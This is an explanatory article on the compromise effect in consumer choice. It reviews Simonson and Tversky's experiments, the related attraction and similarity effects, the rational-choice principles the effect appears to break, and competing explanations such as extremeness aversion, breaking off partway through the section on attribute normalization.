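# The compromise effect: why options gain when they become the middle choice

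## What the compromise effect is and how it was found

The compromise effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often, relative to its rivals, when it lies between two others than when it is at one end of the range. Itamar Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the effect and ran the first experiments on it, in which students chose among everyday products. The effect matters to economists and psychologists because it conflicts with the textbook account of choice, in which each option has a fixed value for each person, regardless of the other options available.

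Three years later, in *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave students pictures, descriptions and prices of 35mm Minolta cameras from a store catalog. One group of 106 chose between a model at $169.99 and a model at $239.99, and split evenly. Another group of 115 saw the same two cameras plus a top-of-the-line model at $469.99. In that group, 22 percent chose the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

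A choice set is the group of options a person can choose from on one occasion. The first group's choice set had two cameras, and the second group's had three. Attributes are the features on which people compare options, here price and quality. An option's share is the percentage of people who choose it. Its relative share compares it with one rival, even when other options are available, and equals its share divided by the combined share of the two. Against the cheapest camera, the middle one had a relative share of 50 percent in the set of two and 57/(57 + 22), or 72 percent, in the set of three.

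When the expensive camera was added, the $239.99 camera, now the middle option, gained seven points and the cheapest lost 28. This is odd because the new camera's 21 percent share would have left the two older cameras with about 39.5 percent each if it had drawn equally from both. Intuition suggests that it should have drawn more from the $239.99 camera, which is the closer substitute.

Simonson and Tversky repeated the study to check whether the effect arose only because people learned about the camera market from seeing the expensive model. This time, people first looked through five cameras, including these three, so everyone knew about the $469.99 model whether or not it was offered to them. The effect appeared again.

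### Three things a new option can do

Two older findings also concern adding a third option to a pair, and they are easy to confuse with the compromise effect. An experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, included two six-packs of beer. One cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Adding a third beer to this pair can illustrate all three effects.

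| Beer added | Compared with the $2.60 beer | Typical result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, quality 70 | Same quality, dearer | The $2.60 beer gains | Attraction effect |
| $2.68, quality 72 | A little better, a little dearer | The $2.60 beer loses more than the $1.80 beer does | Similarity effect |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Much better, much dearer | The $2.60 beer gains on the $1.80 beer | Compromise effect |

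Only the $3.00 beer comes from the experiment; the other two are illustrations. Nobody has a good reason to buy it when a beer of the same quality costs $2.60, but it is not clearly worse than the $1.80 beer, which has a lower rating. Across six product categories, Huber and colleagues found that adding an option like this, called a decoy, increased the share of the option that was clearly better than it. The average increase was about nine percentage points, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. Something similar seems to have happened at the kitchenware company Williams-Sonoma, which sold a bread-maker for $275 and then added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the old one almost doubled. Simonson and Tversky attributed this to the same kind of contrast with a poor deal.

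In the similarity effect, a new option closely resembles an existing one and is about as good, so the two divide the same buyers. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, illustrate this with two cars that split the market 55 to 45. When a third car much like the favorite is added, the two similar cars get 27.5 percent each, and the other car leads with its original 45 percent. Tversky explained the effect in 1972 by supposing that people consider one attribute at a time and discard options that do badly on it. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, explain that this process tends to keep or eliminate similar options together. When similar options are kept, they split the choices between them, while a dissimilar option doesn't have to share.

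The $3.40 beer costs 80 cents more than the $2.60 beer and has 20 more points of quality, the same trade-off as between the first two beers. It is therefore neither a bad deal nor a near-copy. Adding it changes only the position of the $2.60 beer, which used to be the expensive option and is now in the middle.

The similarity and compromise effects therefore work against each other. A new option takes buyers from the option closest to it, but also turns that option into the middle one, which makes it more attractive. Simonson predicted that the middle option would gain share relative to the other original option, but made no firm prediction about whether its absolute share would rise.

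Researchers have not settled on one test for the effect. Simonson and Tversky compare a trio with a pair. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, compare two trios, one with X in the middle and one with Y in the middle, and check whether each does better in the trio where it is the middle option. Roe and colleagues start with three options that tie in every pair and test whether the middle one wins when all three are offered. A recent theory paper, *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), requires the middle option to become the most chosen. This last test can miss a real gain by an option that started far behind. Without a comparison set, it would also count a middle option that leads only because it is a good product. The Minolta camera passes this test, with 57 percent, but the change in its relative share is more informative.

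### Simonson's first experiments

The idea for the effect came partly from a 1983 follow-up to the beer study, in which Joel Huber and Christopher Puto asked participants afterwards about their choices. Some described the favored item as the "safe" or "compromise" one. Simonson reasoned that people might be drawn to a middle option even when no option in the set was inferior. A pilot with 147 students supported the idea, and a larger experiment, Study 1, followed.

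Simonson's participants were 372 students in marketing courses at three universities in the southeastern United States. They read about sets of products, each described by two attributes, and chose one product from each set. The questionnaire also gave the range of each attribute across the whole market, so students could judge whether 24 functions was a lot for a calculator without relying on the options in the set. Simonson showed different sets to different groups and compared their choices. He tested the compromise effect in five categories: televisions, apartments, calculators, mouthwash and calculator batteries.

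An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points larger when it was the compromise than when it was not. Nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant, eight at the 5 percent level and one, for a television, only at the 10 percent level. The gains varied considerably. One mouthwash's share rose only from 36 to 38 percent, while each of the two batteries gained 26 points.

The effect remained after Simonson accounted for the students' tastes. Before choosing, the students had rated the importance of each attribute, and Simonson used these ratings to estimate how appealing each option should be to each student. In a multinomial logit model that included these estimates, the middle position still had a coefficient of 0.63, which means that being in the middle multiplied the odds of choosing an option over a given rival by about 1.9.

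The experiment used two designs. In the television, apartment and battery categories, Simonson began with two options and added a third that was more extreme than one or the other. In the calculator and mouthwash categories, every student chose among three options, but the set of three varied. For example, five calculators, all priced at $12, ranged from few functions and high reliability to many functions and low reliability, and each set contained three adjacent calculators from that range.

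| Functions | Chance of needing repair within two years | Share in set 1 | Share in set 2 | Share in set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | | | 24% |

The 16-function calculator drew 48 percent of choices in the middle and 26 percent at the edge. The 32-function model drew 40 percent in the middle and 29 percent at the edge. The 24-function model drew 45 percent in the middle, compared with 36 percent at one edge and 47 percent at the other. The 47 percent is an apparent exception, but it came from set 1, where almost nobody wanted the 8-function calculator and the other two split nearly the whole market.

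To correct for that, Simonson and Tversky later computed relative shares from these data. The 24-function calculator's share against the 16-function one was 49 percent when it was at the edge of the set and 63 percent when it was in the middle. Its share against the 32-function one fell from 61 percent in the middle to 47 percent at the edge, so the 32-function calculator became the more popular of the two when the set of options shifted by one step. Portable grills that varied in cooking area and weight showed the same pattern, with somewhat larger shifts.

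The moving window keeps the number of options constant, but similarity and compromise still have opposing effects. When the 40-function calculator enters the set, it makes the 32-function model the middle option but also takes some of its buyers. For televisions, Simonson reduced this problem by placing the new model far from the original pair. The battery test avoided it by showing people an option that they could not choose. Because that option could not take any share, any remaining change must come from its presence in the comparison.

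One group chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 percent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 percent chance. In this group, 57 percent chose the 12-hour battery. Another group had the same choice but also read about an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion. This made the 12-hour battery look like the middle option, and 66 percent chose it. A further group, also choosing between the original two, read instead about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6 percent risk. In that group, only 40 percent chose the 12-hour battery and 60 percent chose the 14-hour one. The rise from 57 to 66 percent could be chance, but the difference between 66 and 40 percent is far too large to be.

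One reservation is that people may infer something about a product from the fact that it is unavailable. They might assume that a sold-out product is popular, or that one the shop has dropped was poor. Simonson and Tversky suspected such inferences when they tested unavailable decoys with the attraction effect and the results went in different directions for different products. Study 1 did include another result similar to the battery one, though. The share of students choosing an apartment six miles away rose from 50 to 66 percent when they also read about a closer, shabbier one that they could not rent.

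### Extremeness aversion and its two forms

To explain such results, Simonson and Tversky proposed that an option becomes less appealing when it is extreme in its set and more appealing when it is intermediate. They called this extremeness aversion and derived it from loss aversion, the finding that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They extended this to comparisons between options, proposing that a disadvantage relative to another option counts for more than an equally large advantage.

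An example shows why this favors the middle. Suppose three options score (4, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3) on two attributes, and each point of disadvantage counts double. An extreme option is one point ahead of the middle option on one attribute and one point behind on the other, for a net score of −1. It is two points ahead of the opposite extreme on one attribute and two behind on the other, for −2, so its total is −3. The middle option scores −1 against each extreme, for a total of −2, so it wins. Any two of these options would tie if they were the only ones offered.

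The tie reflects a general feature of the hypothesis. As Chernev (2004) explains in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, neither member of a pair is more extreme than the other, so extremeness requires at least three options. Chernev also found that when both attributes used the same rating scale, an option with equal ratings on the two could seem like the compromise even at the edge of the set. Such options drew 57 to 60 percent of choices when they were at the edge, while the true middle option drew only 21 percent.

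Extremeness aversion can apply to both attributes or to only one. If it applies to both, the middle option gains relative to each extreme when a third option is added to the pair. Simonson and Tversky use the word "compromise" only for this symmetric form. The battery shares fit it, because the 12-hour and 14-hour batteries each gained when the other became the extreme option. If extremeness aversion applies to only one attribute, the middle option gains relative to one extreme but not the other, which is called polarization.

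In one example with cassette players, 51 percent of people chose an Emerson at $39.99 and 49 percent chose a top Sony at $149.99 when those were the only options. When a mid-range Sony at $64.99 was also offered, the Emerson's share fell to 9 percent, while the top Sony kept 43 and the mid-range Sony took 48. Among people who chose either the mid-range Sony or the Emerson, the mid-range Sony's share rose from 55 percent when only those two were offered to 84 percent when all three were. Against the top Sony, its share rose from 40 to 53 percent, which is within the range of chance. People seem to have avoided the lowest quality much more than the highest price. Simonson and Tversky guessed that this was because quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only the means to it, but they had no definite answer.

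Adding a middle option can increase the expensive option's share and leave it the most popular choice. In a small test with about 40 people per group, 45 percent chose cheap binoculars and 55 percent chose expensive ones. Adding a middle pair at $36 reduced the cheap pair's share to 5 percent and raised the expensive pair's to 71 percent, while 24 percent chose the middle pair. When the middle pair had the same magnification but was a bargain at $28, 53 percent chose it, and the cheap pair's share still fell from 45 to 12 percent.

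This leaves some doubt about the Minolta cameras, which Simonson and Tversky present as a case of compromise. The study added only a more expensive model to the two cheaper ones. It never offered the $239.99 and $469.99 cameras as a pair, so we can't tell whether the middle camera would also have gained relative to the most expensive one. Their separate test with Minolta cameras showed polarization in favor of quality.

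## Which principles of rational choice the effect breaks

The compromise effect conflicts with value maximization, the textbook account in which each option x has a fixed value, u(x), for a person, who chooses the option in the set with the highest value. Different people can assign different values to the same option.

Value maximization implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that a person's preference between two options does not depend on what else is in the set. If someone chooses x over y, adding z can lead them to choose z, but not y. Conversely, anyone who picks exactly one option from every possible set, and whose choices satisfy IIA, chooses as a value maximizer would. Their choice from the full range can be ranked first, their choice from the remaining options second, and so on, and they will always pick the highest-ranked option available.

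A shopper breaks IIA if they would buy the $169.99 Minolta from the set of two cameras but the $239.99 one from the set of three. Simonson and Tversky gave the two sets to different people, so they never observed anyone doing this. They saw only that the share of people choosing each camera differed between the two groups. Concluding that individual shoppers break IIA requires a further argument.

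### Choice probabilities and different tastes

One person's choices vary from day to day. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes an experiment by the economist John Hey in which 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average they changed 11 percent of their choices between the first session and the second, and nobody was consistent on every choice across the two. Someone whose choices vary will sometimes seem to break IIA by accident, so theorists also state the principle in terms of probabilities. Let P(x, S) be the probability that a person chooses x from the set S or, for a group, the share of people who choose x from S.

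The best-known version is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The ratio between the probabilities of two options must be the same in every set S that contains them both:

P(x, {x, y}) / P(y, {x, y}) = P(x, S) / P(y, S)

As Chernev explains, a new option then takes share from the existing ones in proportion to what they had. The multinomial logit model, a standard statistical model of choice, has this property. The Minolta shares don't fit this pattern, since the ratio of the $239.99 camera's share to the $169.99 camera's rose from 1 (50/50) in the set of two to 2.6 (57/22) in the set of three.

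However, a changed ratio does not show that anyone was inconsistent. The similarity effect can break Luce's axiom even in a population of perfect value maximizers. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate this with a car market in which half the buyers care mainly about comfort and choose a luxury car, and the other half care mainly about price and choose a cheap one. If a second cheap car takes half of the first one's buyers, the ratio of luxury car buyers to buyers of the original cheap car rises from 1 to 2, even though no buyer has changed their mind about those two cars.

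Differences in taste can also distort comparisons between pairs. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which KitKat beat M&M's by 84 percent to 16 but beat fruit snacks by only 61 to 39. M&M's beat fruit snacks by 58 to 42, even though fruit snacks did better against KitKat. Si shows that a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking of the three snacks could produce exactly these percentages. In that population, 58 percent rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39 percent rank fruit snacks first, and 3 percent rank KitKat first and M&M's last.

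### Regularity and the betweenness inequality

Regularity is a better test of value maximization in group data. It holds if adding an option to a set never raises the share of an option already in it:

P(x, S) ≥ P(x, S plus z)

If everyone maximizes value, regularity must hold whatever their tastes. When z is added, each person either keeps their earlier choice or switches to z, so no existing option can gain a buyer. A violation of regularity too large to be chance therefore means that at least some people are not maximizing value.

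The betweenness inequality is about a middle option y that lies between x and z on every attribute. Adding z should hurt y relatively more than it hurts x, or at least not less, because y is the closer substitute for z. In symbols, with T for the set of all three:

P(y, {x, y}) ≥ P(y, T) / [P(x, T) + P(y, T)]

The right-hand side of the inequality is y's share relative to x after z is added. The same inequality applies to y's share relative to z when x is added. The compromise effect violates this inequality because the middle option's relative share rises when it should fall or stay the same.

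| Principle | Must it hold if everyone maximizes value? | The $239.99 camera, from two options to three |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's constant ratio | No | Ratio to the cheapest camera rises from 1 to 2.6 |
| Regularity | Yes | Share rises from 50 to 57 percent |
| Betweenness inequality | Only with an added assumption about tastes | Relative share rises from 50 to 72 percent |

Luce's axiom implies the other two principles. If a new option takes the same fraction of every existing share, none of those shares can grow, and the ratios between them do not change. The reverse does not hold, because the car market satisfies regularity but not Luce's axiom.

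Rieskamp and colleagues mostly work with a weaker form of IIA, in which only the order of two options has to stay the same when a third is added. This form doesn't imply regularity. For example, if the new option takes 5 percent, shares of 60 and 40 percent could become 65 and 30. The order is unchanged, but the leading option has gained share, which regularity rules out.

### One hundred camera buyers

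Suppose 100 buyers each have a fixed ranking of the three Minolta cameras. When only the two cheaper models are available, 50 buyers choose each. When the $469.99 model is added, some buyers switch to it, but nobody switches between the two older models, because their rankings are fixed. The middle camera's share relative to the cheapest one then depends entirely on how many of the top camera's buyers come from each older model.

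| Buyers who move to the top camera | $169.99 | $239.99 | $469.99 | Middle camera's relative share against the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, all from the middle camera | 50 | 29 | 21 | 37% |
| 21, half from each | 39.5 | 39.5 | 21 | 50% |
| 21, all from the cheapest camera | 29 | 50 | 21 | 63% |
| 30, all from the cheapest camera | 20 | 50 | 30 | 71% |
| *Shares in the experiment (percent)* | *22* | *57* | *21* | *72%* |

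If the top camera draws its 21 buyers from the middle one, as intuition suggests, the middle camera's relative share falls to 37 percent. Even if all 21 come from the cheapest camera, the middle camera's relative share reaches only 63 percent. Because the middle camera cannot gain buyers, its relative share can rise further only if more people leave the cheapest one. For that share to reach about 71 percent, 30 people have to leave the cheapest camera.

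Those 30 people have unusual tastes. They like the most expensive camera best but chose the cheapest over the middle one, so they rank the middle camera last. Also, none of the 50 people who prefer the middle camera to the cheapest can prefer the most expensive one to the middle one.

Such a population would satisfy value maximization and still show a compromise effect. Its shares of 20, 50 and 30 percent are close enough to those in the experiment that, with 115 participants, chance could explain the difference. The argument against value maximization therefore depends on ruling out populations like this.

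Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, do so with an assumption that they call the ranking condition. What such a condition has to guarantee follows from the arithmetic. When z arrives, the people who rank z first leave the contest between x and y. The middle option y gains on x only if the people who leave were less likely than average to prefer y to x. Value maximization therefore implies the betweenness inequality as long as the following holds:

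P(y preferred to x, among people who rank z first) ≥ P(y preferred to x, among everyone)

For the cameras, at least half of the people who like the $469.99 model best must prefer the $239.99 model to the $169.99 one. This seems likely, because someone willing to pay $469.99 presumably cares a lot about quality and would want the better of the two remaining cameras if the top one were sold out.

More generally, few people are likely to rank the middle option last. Suppose a person values a camera by adding a score for quality to a score for price. If the middle camera is halfway between the other two on both scores, its total is halfway between theirs, so it can't be the worst of the three. It could come last if it offered little more quality than the cheapest model for a lot more money. It could also come last for people with all-or-nothing needs, such as a photographer who wants the top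 model for professional work and otherwise only a cheap spare. A few buyers may well think this way, but in the example all of the top camera's customers would have to. Simonson and Tversky describe the conditions they needed as very plausible and report that data confirmed them.

Simonson's battery experiment, in which the added option was unavailable, supports the same conclusion without any assumption about tastes. Unless people inferred something from a battery being unavailable, value maximizers would have produced the same shares in every group, apart from chance, whatever their rankings. The actual shares differed by far more than chance would explain.

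### Why the camera result is not a failure of regularity

Some accounts describe the compromise effect as a violation of regularity. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019), for instance, retells the camera study this way. But in its version, about half of the participants choose the middle camera in both groups, and an unchanged share satisfies regularity.

In the actual study, the middle camera's share rose from 50 to 57 percent, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.7 points. If the true share had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The evidence for a compromise effect comes from the relative share, which rose by 22 points with a standard error of 6.8. Simonson and Tversky write that the effect need not violate regularity.

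Whether an effect breaks regularity matters for choosing a model of behavior. In a random utility model, people choose the option with the highest value, but values vary between people or occasions. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, some flexible models of this kind can account for compromise effects. None can account for a failure of regularity, because adding a third option can't make either of the first two more likely to have the highest value.

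The attraction effect violates regularity more clearly. Simonson and Tversky offered 60 people an Emerson microwave and a larger Panasonic, both at 35 percent off, and 43 percent chose the Panasonic. Another 60 people could also choose a still larger Panasonic at only 10 percent off. Only 13 percent chose it, but the first Panasonic's share rose to 60 percent. This increase is significant at the 5 percent level only on a one-sided test, but Rieskamp and colleagues cite many other studies with the same result, including some on gambles, job applicants and political candidates.

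Regularity also failed in five of the seven tests in Simonson and Tversky's main demonstration of polarization, the one-sided form of extremeness aversion. In one test, 43 percent of people chose a dental plan that covered 90 percent of costs for $240 a year over one that covered 50 percent for $130. When a plan covering 67 percent for $195 was also available, the most generous plan's share was higher, at 55 percent, even though it was an extreme option. The new compromise plan got 12 percent and the cheapest got 33.

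The increase from 43 to 55 percent could easily be chance, since each group had fewer than 60 people. The researchers also tried two cheaper middle plans, and the top plan's share rose to 47 and 45 percent. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three comparisons share a baseline group. If that group happened to contain unusually few people who preferred the top plan, all three would look like failures of regularity.

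### Is it always a mistake to break IIA?

Economists often treat IIA as a requirement of rationality, so a person who breaks it seems to have made an error. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagrees. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

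A polite guest likes cake but will not take the largest slice. If there is a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. Adding the large slice changes the guest's choice between the other two, which breaks IIA. But the guest follows the same sensible rule both times, which is to take as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice.

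The shopper who switches from the $169.99 camera to the $239.99 one when a $469.99 model is added shows the same pattern of choices. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether they came from good manners or extremeness aversion.

Sen calls this menu dependence, where the menu is the set of available options. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* gives a similar example, in which a person leaves the last apple on the table but would take one if there were several. The two choices look inconsistent only if we ignore that the menus differ.

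One reply is that Sen's examples wrongly treat two different options as one. For the polite guest, taking a medium slice when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when a larger one remains. If we count these acts as separate options, the guest has not reversed a preference, and IIA still holds.

This reply would make IIA impossible to break. If the description of an option can include the rest of the menu, then the $239.99 camera in a set of two and the same camera in a set of three are also different options, and the shopper has not broken IIA either. No option would appear on two different menus, so IIA could not be used to predict what people will choose when the menu changes. The redescribed options also include pairs that nobody can choose between, because no host can offer the medium slice as both the largest and the second largest at once.

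To avoid this, we need a rule about which features of the menu belong in the description. It seems reasonable to include whether a slice is the largest, because greed matters to the guest, and to leave out the color of another slice's plate. But as Sen argues, that judgment depends on what the guest cares about or should care about.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead leave the options as they are and state the norm separately. A person passes their test by choosing the best option that the norm permits. The polite guest passes, and the rule still makes a prediction that could be wrong, which is that the guest will take the second largest of four slices.

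The camera buyer would need a comparable reason, and politeness isn't one, because buying the most expensive camera doesn't deprive anyone else of it. A shopper who thinks the range of models shows what an ordinary photographer needs has a reason to care which models are on offer. It is much harder to defend a shopper who learns nothing from the $469.99 camera but still likes the $239.99 one better because the more expensive one is available.

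## Why people choose the middle option

Whether a shopper has a good reason to switch to the $239.99 camera depends on why they switch. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. People may want a choice they can defend, dislike options that do badly on any attribute, learn something from the range on offer, or have trouble comparing the options. More than one of these could be true, and several lead to the same choices, so researchers can rarely tell which is right just from the share of people who choose each option.

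### Reasons and safe choices

Simonson predicted the effect by reasoning that people who can't tell which option they value most will look for reasons to pick one. Someone who is unsure whether functions or reliability matter more in a calculator can justify choosing the middle one because it offers some of both. The middle option is also the safest when people whose tastes are unknown will judge the choice, because it can't be very far from what they would have wanted. Simonson therefore expected a stronger effect among people who thought others would judge their choice.

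The pilot study supported this. Simonson told some of the 147 students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain them, and promised the others complete confidentiality. The compromise effect appeared in both groups but was significantly stronger in the group that expected to be judged (t = 2.19).

Study 1 did not confirm that the compromise effect is larger when people expect an audience. Students in the audience group had to print their names, initial each page and read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by last name. The compromise effect was on average only 2.6 percentage points larger in this group. In the logit model, expecting an audience added just 0.05 to the middle position's coefficient of 0.63, with a standard error of 0.11. The attraction effect, however, was stronger among students who expected an audience.

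Simonson suspected that some classes had not taken seriously the threat of having to justify their choices. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the audience group rated the chance of this at only 4.2, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group. Students at Simonson's own university found the threat more convincing, and there the compromise effect was significantly stronger in the audience group. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because Simonson seems to have examined that university separately only to explain the weak overall result.

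In Study 2, a hundred psychology students predicted how a marketing class would react to particular choices. They thought an option would attract less criticism when it was in the middle, but would be no easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would criticize a student who tends to avoid middle options more than one who tends to choose them, and 35 said the opposite. They called the middle choice safe, but also described people who keep choosing it as "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity." If people choose the middle option with others in mind, they probably do so to avoid criticism rather than because it is easier to justify.

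In a third study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing calculators, mouthwash and televisions. When they chose the middle option, 71 percent of their accounts were longer than the median, compared with 32 percent when they chose an extreme one. They were also more likely to say the decision was hard and to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their choice when they chose the middle option. Most of those who chose it gave its position as a reason, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative."

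These accounts are good evidence that people notice the middle position and consider it a respectable reason for a choice, but weaker evidence that the position changes what they choose, because every student saw the same sets. Students without a strong preference might have both talked for longer and chosen the middle option, without either causing the other. Students could also have cited the middle position to justify a choice that had another cause.

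The theory also has to explain why the effect appears when choices are confidential. Simonson answers that people also want to justify their decisions to themselves. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because an experimenter can keep a choice private but can't remove the person's own wish for a good reason.

### Losses relative to the other options

Extremeness aversion, which Simonson and Tversky derived from loss aversion, doesn't require an audience, real or imagined. They proposed a formal version of it, the contingent additive model, in which people judge each attribute by how far an option is above the lowest level in the set. With two attributes, the value of option x in set S is:

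V(x, S) = w₁f₁(x₁ − m₁) + w₂f₂(x₂ − m₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the option's scores, m₁ and m₂ are the lowest scores in the set, and w₁ and w₂ are the attribute weights. The functions f₁ and f₂ convert distance above the minimum into value. If both are strictly concave, so each further step up adds less than the previous one, the model produces a compromise effect.

Square roots are a simple example. Take the options (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with equal weights of 1.

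| Option | Value in the set of two | Value in the set of three |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | √0 + √1 = 1 | √0 + √2 = 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | √1 + √0 = 1 | √1 + √1 = 2 |
| (2, 0) | | √2 + √0 = 1.41 |

(1, 1) and (0, 2) tie when they are the only options. Adding (2, 0) lowers the minimum on the second attribute from 1 to 0, which puts both of them one point further above it. That point adds 1 to the value of (1, 1), because it is the first above the minimum, but only 0.41 to the value of (0, 2), because it is the second.

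Polarization, where only one extreme loses ground, occurs in the model when one function is concave and the other is a straight line. In the experiments, the loser was usually the cheap, low-quality option. The model does not reproduce this result if the concave function is used for quality, which we can check by treating the first score as quality and the second as savings.

| Concave function applies to | Cheap (0, 2) | Middle (1, 1) | Top (2, 0) |
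|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and savings | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Quality only | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Savings only | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

In all three cases, neighboring options tie when only those two are compared. When only quality has a concave function, the top option does worse, the opposite of what happened with the cassette players. The function for savings must be concave to match the data. The cheap option appeals only through its low price, so it loses the most when additional savings add less value.

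In *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004) fitted two models to choices among audio speakers that differed in power and price. In the concave model, the function for price was more sharply curved than the one for power. In the loss-aversion model, people were more averse to losing power than to losing money. The two models describe the same pattern in different terms. Kivetz and colleagues also doubt that compromise and polarization are separate phenomena. They expect most choices to show some aversion to extremes on both attributes, but more on one than on the other.

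In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, from *Context-Dependent Preferences*, people compare the options directly with each other. An option's value has two parts. The first is a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that depend on options the person has seen before. The second is the sum of its scores against each rival in the set. Each score is A/(A + D), where A is the option's total advantage over that rival and D is its total disadvantage, with disadvantages weighted more heavily than advantages.

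In this model, the middle option is favored only if large disadvantages count more than proportionally. If every disadvantage counted double, the same three options would tie, because neighbors would score 1/(1 + 2) against each other and the two extremes would score 2/(2 + 4), both of which equal one third. But if a disadvantage of one point counts as 2 and a disadvantage of two points counts as 6, each extreme scores only 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25, against the other. Each extreme then totals 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the middle option.

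A model based on loss aversion could fit people's choices well even if they don't experience an option's shortcomings as losses. Kivetz and colleagues describe their own models as "as-if" models, which can capture the effect whatever mental process causes it. Calling a lower rating a loss also extends the original meaning of loss aversion considerably, because nobody in these experiments owned any of the products.

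A fixed dislike of extremes also doesn't fully explain the pattern. *Asymmetric Impact Context Advantaged versus Disadvantaged Options* reports that context effects are more common when the new option is close to the less popular member of the original pair. The authors attribute this partly to people using different strategies for different choices. In Simonson's battery results, the less popular 14-hour battery gained 17 points when it became the middle option, while the 12-hour one gained nine. This fits the pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

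### What people learn from the choice set

A change in the options can also give people a good reason to change their minds. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant, where the waiter offers salmon or a more expensive steak. The diner would order steak in a good restaurant but doesn't trust this one, so orders salmon. The waiter then mentions that snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner hates both, but takes them as a sign of a skilled kitchen and switches to steak.

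The diner's choices break IIA even though the diner's tastes have not changed. The diner always preferred steak from a good kitchen and salmon from a bad one, and inferred from the longer menu which kind of kitchen this was.

In 1995 the marketing scholar Birger Wernerfelt applied similar reasoning to the compromise effect. As Kivetz and colleagues summarize it, buyers are unsure which level of an attribute suits them but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They use the available options to infer what other people want, then find their own place in the range.

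Suppose a shopper knows little about cameras but knows that about 60 percent of buyers are keener photographers. If there are two models, the shopper might assume that the cheaper one is for the less keen half of buyers, and choose it. If there are three, the shopper might assume that the basic model is for the least keen fifth and the top model for the keenest fifth, and choose the middle one. If everyone reasoned this way, the models' shares would go from 50 and 50 percent to 20, 60 and 20 percent, which is very close to the 22, 57 and 21 percent in the Minolta experiment.

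This explanation works only if shoppers expect most buyers to belong near the middle of the range. If they thought each of the three cameras was meant for a third of buyers, a third of shoppers would choose each one, and the middle camera would not gain on the cheapest.

Simonson and Tversky's second camera study, in which everyone first looked through the same five cameras, is the most direct evidence against this account. Shoppers who used those five to find their place in the range should have reached the same conclusion whether they were then offered two cameras or three, but the compromise effect still appeared.

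This rules out the idea that the effect occurs only because the $469.99 camera reveals that such expensive models exist. But people could still infer from the choice set that the three cameras on offer are a better guide to what ordinary buyers want than the five in the catalog. Simonson and Tversky also don't report shares for this study, so we can't tell whether the extra information made the effect smaller. Inference could explain part of the original result even if it can't explain all of it.

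Simonson's calculator experiment supports the same conclusion. Students read that calculators on the market had between 6 and 98 functions. The middle options in the three sets had 16, 24 and 32 functions, all well below the midpoint of 52. Students who used the market range to judge what was moderate had no reason to change their choices when the set shifted by one calculator, yet the calculators' shares changed. However, the questionnaire gave only the limits of the range, so students might have guessed that most calculators were near the bottom.

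Other experiments show that people respond to context even when it is hard to see what they could learn from it. Simonson and Tversky had students choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. In the first few choices, an extra coupon meant giving up $5 for some students and $15 for others. Everyone then chose from the same gifts, where an extra coupon meant giving up $10. Of the students who had seen the $5 rate, 73 percent took the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent of those who had seen the $15 rate. Yet the students could not have learned from the earlier rates how much they would enjoy a book. This experiment tested contrast with earlier trade-offs, not the compromise effect, so it makes a purely informational explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

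### Limits on comparison

The fourth group of explanations starts with how people take in and compare attribute values. One idea is normalization, in which the brain registers a value only in proportion to the others around it. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) proposes that people compare options two at a time, one attribute at a time, which is also what eye-tracking studies suggest they do. For each attribute n, option x scores the following against a rival y:

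xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ)

The value of x is the sum of these scores over all attributes and rivals. The same difference changes the scores less when the numbers are large. For example, values of 2 and 1 give scores of 0.67 and 0.33, but values of 12 and 11 give 0.52 and 0.48.

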